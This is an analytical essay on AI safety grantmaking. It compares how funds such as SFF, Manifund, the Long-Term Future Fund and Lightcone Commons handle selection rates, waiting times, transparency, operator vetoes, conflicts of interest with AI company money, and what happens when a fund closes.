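More than 95 percent of the applications SFF evaluated had already received a speculation grant. Clark, in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, reported this figure as SFF's approval rate for speculation grants, but it mostly counts applicants whom Speculators had already let in. Newcomers need to know how many applicants the Speculators turn away, and SFF doesn't seem to publish that number.

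grantmaking.ai gives the fullest account of its funnel. It is a new programme under Manifund, and one donor, Anton Makiievskyi, supplied $1 million for its first round. According to Manifund, the programme screened out 143 of the 581 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91. Only 33 got money, about $30,300 each. Funding the other 58 endorsed projects at the same average would have cost another $1.76 million, so the shortage of money turned away more endorsed projects than the round could fund. The payout page on Manifund shows grants of $10,000 to $50,000, for projects as different as an AI safety community in Argentina and a postdoc on checking how companies train advanced models. Several entries name the reviewer who recommended the grant.

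Most of each application was public, so someone could follow the 548 unfunded projects and compare them with the funded ones, which other funds have not done. But one reader of the launch announcement worried that this openness would let the first few comments or well-known names sway reviewers, and suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately first. The organisers had considered preventing reviewers from seeing one another's scores but decided against it for this round.

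### How long do applicants wait?

| Programme | What it told applicants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–2023 | Within 8 weeks, typically 4 | Median of 29 days, average of about two months |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | By 28 July | Round closed in July |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | About two weeks | 12 days on average |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | About 23 October | Report on the round by mid-November |
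| Schmidt Sciences, first two calls of 2026 | By the end of summer | No winners announced by 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks | Application form warns of longer waits |

The Long-Term Future Fund's median wait looks respectable, but the average is twice as long, so some applicants waited many months. A shortage of money caused part of the delay. According to the discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* (2023), the fund put on hold about 40 percent of the grants that met its standard, the weakest ones, because it didn't know how much it would raise. One commenter had just spoken to an applicant who knew nothing about this. Someone deciding whether to renew a lease or accept another job would have found it useful to hear that the fund liked their project but might not have the money.

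The fund's managers agreed with much of the criticism, particularly that their website should have set more accurate expectations. One of them added that applicants made similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, SFF and Longview. An experienced fundraiser guessed that taking two months was still faster than about 80 percent of institutional funders.

SFF's 2026 round took more than five months, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that problems with the process had delayed decisions. Manifund's Falcon Fund aims to decide within a week on grants that are mostly between $25,000 and $150,000. BlueDot takes about four weeks to decide on its Seed Grants, which can reach $200,000. A fund can therefore decide quickly even on fairly large grants if it takes applications all year and gives a few people the authority to decide. Nobody has shown whether the faster funds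 choose worse projects.

Applicants face paperwork as well as a wait. Clark, who runs a small company in rural Michigan, formed a company to apply to SFF in April 2026, was turned down by an online bank, and filled in the template for charities before finding the one for businesses. Clark praised SFF for letting applicants edit their forms after submitting, and also praised an evaluator, Liron Shapira, who had offered to read people's descriptions and told Clark that the first version was too abstract.

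The most useful rejection Clark received came from the Mozilla Foundation, which had more than 1,000 applicants for 10 places. Its email gave the acceptance rate and described what the strongest applications had in common. Sending such an email takes a funder almost no effort, because everyone gets the same message. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) similarly told the 612 unsuccessful applicants that some of them had great ideas that the programme couldn't evaluate deeply enough or couldn't afford to support.

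### What funds publish about their grants

The Long-Term Future Fund once explained its grants in detail, but the explanations got shorter as the number of grants grew. In its *December 2021* report, the fund cited its managers' limited time and expected to describe most future grants in a single sentence. Grantees could also ask to be left out of the public reports, and 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, did so in the 16 months to April 2023. The last report with any commentary covers the period to March 2024, so the fund published none for its final two years or more.

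Its grants still appear in a public database, but the database can be incomplete and slow to update. On 1 November 2026 it showed $0.69 million in grants from the fund for the year, less than half the $1.52 million shown in a chart on the EA Funds website. EA Funds had added seven grants from the first quarter only in the previous two weeks.

Larger funders' public records have gaps too. Coefficient Giving's database omits its $160 million grant to Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The ARM Fund has announced no grants on its website since it launched in 2023. The regrantors' explanations on Manifund are easier to check later. Richard Ngo, for example, gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, because he thought that hands-on experiments were probably the best form of outreach and that Apart had run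 them well. A donor can check in two years whether Apart's trainees went on to do useful work.

The Transformative AI Fund had not published its first quarterly report by the start of November, almost three months after its launch. The database listed none of the fund's grants either, but at that point it had no third-quarter grants from any of the EA Funds.

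## Who controls a fund, and what happens when it closes?

Once the engineer's $1,000 reaches CEA, it belongs to CEA, and the charity's board is legally responsible for spending it on the fund's purposes. The board could overrule Lundin, appoint someone else or close the fund. But boards seldom read grant applications, and in practice the people who do the work or supply the money usually control a fund. Lundin decides which projects to put forward, CEA's staff decide which payments are safe to make, and anyone who gave most of the fund's money could change its direction by threatening to stop giving.

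The table shows how people in these positions can stop a grant at five funders.

| Funder | Managers or evaluators | Host or operator | Largest donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Can reject the application | CEA can refuse to pay | Can stop giving to the fund |
| Manifund | A regrantor can decline, though another may accept | Can veto the grant | Can switch to another regrantor |
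| Coefficient Giving | Senior staff can refuse an investigator's case | The body that holds the money can refuse to pay | Can rule out a whole area |
| SFF | Can leave a project off their own lists | SFC can decline to arrange the grant | Can cut or drop a recommendation |
| Lightcone Commons | Can leave a project off their own lists | Can refuse to process a payment, but the funder can pay directly | Can withhold only their own share |

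A large donor can stop funding a whole area. When Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2024, staff at its partner Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money there, however good they thought a project was. An operator tends to object to individual grants, often late in the process, and its authority to do so is less obvious because the money belongs to someone else.

### The grants SFF's operator refused

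SFF had an open dispute about this in 2026. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which works mainly for Tallinn, operates SFF. According to Manifund, SFC's chief executive is Ethan Ashkie and its two board members are Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad.

During the main round, SFF tried eligibility rules meant to keep it from funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Stein-Perlman complained that the rules were confusing, wasted evaluators' time, left several groups of people uncertain and could make SFF miss some good grants. Another evaluator did not describe their biggest concern because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled a final policy in September.

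SFC also wanted outside advice on proposals that might do harm. It invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding to join an Advisory Organizations Panel. Those that accepted reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants and gave a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstained. SFC at first told evaluators and Speculators that the panel voted on grants and could veto them. It corrected this in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), a page dated 9 September. The panel's opinions are not binding, and it has no formal role in the S-process. Ashkie took responsibility for the mistake, which SFC blamed on internal confusion about the panel's purpose.

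The correction matters because it settles who is accountable, although a rejected applicant gets the same result from a panel veto as from an SFC refusal. SFC made the decisions, so it cannot say that other organisations blocked a grant. In an update on the same day, which Manifund quotes, Ashkie said the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that SFC had not facilitated some applications that evaluators had recommended. Manifund's account doesn't name those applications or give their number.

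SFC argues that it is responsible for the effects of the grants it helps arrange, so it must be free to decline them. It is most likely to decline a grant when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. It does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. If AI brings more chaos in the coming years, SFC expects to refuse more grants and consult the panel more often.

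There is a good case for giving someone this power. In an S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded even if all the others consider it dangerous. The funders can refuse, but they use the process because they don't want to examine every application. An operator that sees all the lists is well placed to notice a harmful grant.

The policy's vagueness is harder to defend. It is fairly easy to tell whether someone advocates violence, but almost any protest, or any warning that AI could kill everyone, might inflame public discussion. SFC cannot avoid this problem by excluding advocacy altogether, because its main client, Tallinn, wants policies that legislators must be persuaded to adopt. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) lists liability laws, labelling requirements and speed limits on training AI models among his priorities.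 SFC therefore has to judge the tone of each campaign, and applicants cannot easily predict the result.

The timing made things worse, because clear limits before the April deadline would have saved applicants and evaluators work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had told applicants that evaluators on every track of the main round would consider all applications with guaranteed eligibility. It never promised that a recommendation would lead to a payment, so SFC broke no explicit commitment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gives feedback only to applicants who receive a recommendation, so a group that SFC refused may never learn that evaluators had wanted to fund it.

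The panel also has a conflict of interest. Nine organisations take part, and the four that agreed to be named are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. FAR AI is an SFF grantee, so it may be judging groups that compete with it for the same money. A research organisation may also sincerely dislike a protest group's strategy. So that panel members can speak freely, SFC shares each organisation's answers only with SFC staff and the funders. Evaluators and Speculators typically see only the number of positive and negative opinions. An applicant therefore cannot find out who objected or answer the objection. The panel has no veto, which limits the harm this can do, but its description doesn't cover what a member should do when a rival's grant comes up.

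SFC's refusal does not legally prevent Tallinn or Moskovitz from paying for a project another way. If they don't, either they agree with SFC or they don't want the trouble of arranging the grant themselves. An outsider can't tell which, so can't tell whether SFC overruled its clients or did what they wanted.

### A recommendation withdrawn after its announcement

SFF's 2026 round showed that funders can drop a grant after it has been recommended. The recommendations, published on 30 September, included one for John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher whose work SFF had also supported in 2025. On 3 October SFF withdrew it, saying that Wentworth had made public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and that it had learned of them only after the announcement. Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, but the funders would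 not pay the rest of the money. Manifund, which quotes the notice, does not say what the statements were.

In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Shapira discussed the decision with Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, and linked to Wentworth's 8 October response. By then the decision had become part of a wider argument about how people in AI safety should behave in public.

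SFF had never described its announcements as binding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warned that some grants might fall through if Tallinn found them difficult or slow to finalise, and the 2026 page warned that details could change. Still, an applicant who reads that paperwork might hold up a grant will not expect to lose it over public statements. Donors are entitled to choose whom they are associated with, and it would be odd to make them pay someone whose views they find repugnant. But losing a grant harms grantees, who may have signed a lease or left a job because of an announcement. They can reduce this risk by waiting for the money, but that adds further delay when SFF's main round is already slow.

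A rule about grantees' conduct would be fairer if SFF stated it before people applied. Without a stated rule, grantees have to guess which opinions could lose them their funding, and the cautious ones may stop saying anything controversial. This matters because the field relies on people to criticise powerful companies and one another. But no rule could cover everything a grantee might say, so funders would still want some discretion.

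### Objecting at Lightcone Commons

Funders in Lightcone Commons can refuse to fund a grant, but they cannot stop another funder from making it. Evaluators can recommend any organisation or individual, and they cannot block grants either. Habryka expects participants to disagree strongly about some projects and still share the cost of others. Mowshowitz calls the result a neutral platform, open to anyone the other participants trust to respect confidentiality.

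Habryka keeps the right to refuse to process a particular grant, and is sometimes legally required to. The funder can then pay the grantee directly, if they are willing to do the paperwork and can legally pay that kind of recipient. In that case, a refusal at Lightcone Commons should only be an inconvenience, whereas at SFF an operator's refusal ended some applicants' chances of funding in that round.

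Funders also find it harder to change their minds. A funder who made a discovery like SFF's after a round closed would have to pay, persuade Lightcone to make an exception, or be banned from later rounds. Grantees therefore get a firmer promise than SFF offers, but its strength depends on how strictly Lightcone enforces the ban.

The disadvantage is that nobody can stop a harmful grant if one funder is determined to make it. The other participants can see most of the evaluations and so can argue against the grant, but they have no vote. SFC's power to object protects against this. Which system is safer depends on whether overconfident funders do more damage than overcautious operators, and neither system has run under these rules long enough to show that.

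The operator of a neutral platform still has influence. Habryka recruits the evaluators and is one of the 15 himself, and his staff screen the applications. Lundin, Parikh, Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz are also among the 15, so someone who applies to both the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons may be assessed by some of the same people twice. The overlap extends to larger programmes, since Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety work. Applicants can therefore get fewer independent opinions than there are funds in the field.

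### Money from AI companies

A fund can also lose its independence to the industry it is meant to watch. AI companies, their employees and their investors have much of the money that might go to AI safety, and they stand to gain or lose from the work that money supports. Funders have very different policies on accepting it.

Astralis has the strictest rule on donors. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and it says that no single donor dominates its pool. These rules protect it from pressure and from the suspicion of pressure, which could damage its work just as much. Astralis supports cooperation on AI between countries, including in China, and is considering grants for the oversight of AI companies. Chinese officials might distrust a group funded by an American company or the American government, and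 an AI company could dismiss criticism funded by a competitor's employees.

The drawback is that Astralis cannot accept gifts from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose new wealth other funds hope to attract. Manifund's description of the rule also doesn't mention shareholders, so an outside investor with a large stake in Anthropic might be able to give millions, even though a junior engineer there could not give $1,000. Astralis may deal with such cases under its gift acceptance policy, which requires donors to qualify.

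The gap matters because investors finance a good deal of the field. Shapira calls Tallinn, SFF's main funder, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and enjoys the irony that some of the company's value is returning as grants to reduce the risks of AI. A campaign for stricter laws on AI companies could lower the value of Tallinn's shares, so if SFF declines to fund one, outsiders may suspect a financial motive, whatever the real reason. Tallinn's stated priorities are some evidence against that suspicion, since they include limits on training and liability for harm, which would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors.

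The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, has four AI companies among its donors. They profit from AI and arguably ought to pay for research on its dangers, but they may prefer research that doesn't embarrass them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, one of the fund's aims is to make standardised outside evaluations of advanced AI possible, so it could pay for tests of its donors' products. An independent administrator reduced the risk of donors influencing grants until 2025, when the Forum took over. The fund could still reduce that risk by letting outside reviewers make the final decisions and by publishing their names and criteria.

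Coefficient Giving faces a related conflict of interest because it sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies as well as making grants. If it kept its shares, its grants for AI policy could raise or lower their value. In October 2026, it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default donate all their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. If a new law helped a company and raised the value of a $10 million investment to $50 million, the charity would receive the whole gain and Coefficient's budget would not grow.

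Under this policy, Coefficient gives up any returns on its investments, which could otherwise have paid for more AI safety work. Manifund reports that, according to the malaria charity, Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The charity gets shares whose value is uncertain. The policy also leaves some conflicts in place, because it applies only by default and doesn't cover what Coefficient's donors own personally. It is still stricter than the usual practice on Manifund, where the proceeds of an investment return to the regrantor's account. A regrantor there who holds a stake in an AI company and also funds policy work has the conflict that Coefficient is trying to avoid.

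### What happened to the Long-Term Future Fund's money

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million unspent, because its managers wanted to do other things. Formally, CEA could have appointed a new team and kept the name, as it did in 2018 when a committee replaced Nick Beckstead. But the managers thought donors had trusted them in particular to use the money well, so they decided it was right to close the fund. The name was retired too, so that Lundin's fund would have to earn its own reputation.

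They divided the balance in two. About $2.8 million was for existing applicants and other projects within the old fund's scope, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons lists about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which leaves roughly $0.8 million for other routes or later grants. Lundin could suggest grants from the $2.8 million, but the old managers made the final decisions. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant.

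The use of the $2.8 million comfortably meets EA Funds' 2025 promise to spend each fund's donations only on that fund's grants. The people donors had trusted chose the grants, many of the applicants had already applied to the old fund, and Lightcone waived its fees, so none of the money paid for the platform. Only the procedure changed. Projects needed a place in an evaluator's funding order instead of a high enough average score, but donors had no promise about how the managers' votes would be counted.

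The $0.9 million transfer is a less clear case. It probably met the literal terms of the restriction, because the money stayed in the same charity and reducing risks from AI was well within the old fund's scope. But the new fund is narrower, so someone who gave to the old one to help prevent pandemics might object, though most of the old fund's grants were for AI by 2026.

The change of decision-maker is a bigger departure. If donors had trusted particular managers, it is odd to give almost a quarter of the money to a team they had never heard of. Parikh argued that a fund with no money would have to spend its first months fundraising before it could promise anyone a grant. He also wanted individuals with early projects to be able to apply at any time without an introduction, which had been one of the old fund's main uses. Donors to the old fund might well accept these reasons, and Parikh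 stayed on as an adviser, but the managers made the decision on the donors' behalf.

Asking the donors would have been complicated because the fund had been spending pooled gifts for nine years, and nobody could say whose money was left. Many donors would also have claimed tax relief, which makes it awkward for a charity to return a gift. EA Funds could perhaps have let recent donors choose between the old managers and the new team. It would be clearer to tell donors, before they give, who will decide what happens to the balance if the managers leave.

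The Transformative AI Fund's seed grant of about $1 million appears to have come mostly or entirely from this $0.9 million transfer. If so, the engineer has less reason to worry that the seed donor would have topped the fund up anyway, because the old fund has closed and has no money left.

### When the money or the administrator goes

The Long-Term Future Fund still had money for applicants after it lost its managers, whereas the FTX Future Fund lost its money first. It depended on the wealth of the people behind the FTX exchange. When the exchange collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had already made plans around those grants. Recipients who had already been paid could also lose the money, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments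 it made before it failed. FTX later sued Lightcone, among others.

Cash already held by a separate charity, like the $3.7 million in the Long-Term Future Fund, would have helped those grantees, and so would a larger number of unrelated donors. A committee or conflict-of-interest policy would not have protected them. Astralis, with more than a dozen donors, is less exposed to one person's misfortune than SFF, which has two funders. SFF is also exposed to the price of Anthropic's shares if Tallinn's stake makes up a large part of the money he can give.

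When the Meridian Institute, which administered the AI Safety Fund, announced its closure in June 2025, applicants to the fund's latest calls were still waiting for decisions. The fund kept its donors, and the Frontier Model Forum took over and announced the grants that December. The handover may have lengthened the applicants' wait, but it suggests that a fund can survive the loss of its administrator if the donors stay and somebody is ready to take over.

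Lightcone Commons may face a similar test. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked why Lightcone Infrastructure should coordinate other people's giving when it seemed close to bankruptcy in each of its own recent donation drives. The platform's design limits the risk to funders, who keep their money until a round closes and can pay grantees without Lightcone. If Lightcone failed between rounds, funders would lose the software, the applications and the evaluators' notes, but little or none of their money. Donors to an ordinary pooled fund give their money at the start, so they depend much more on the finances of the charity that holds it.
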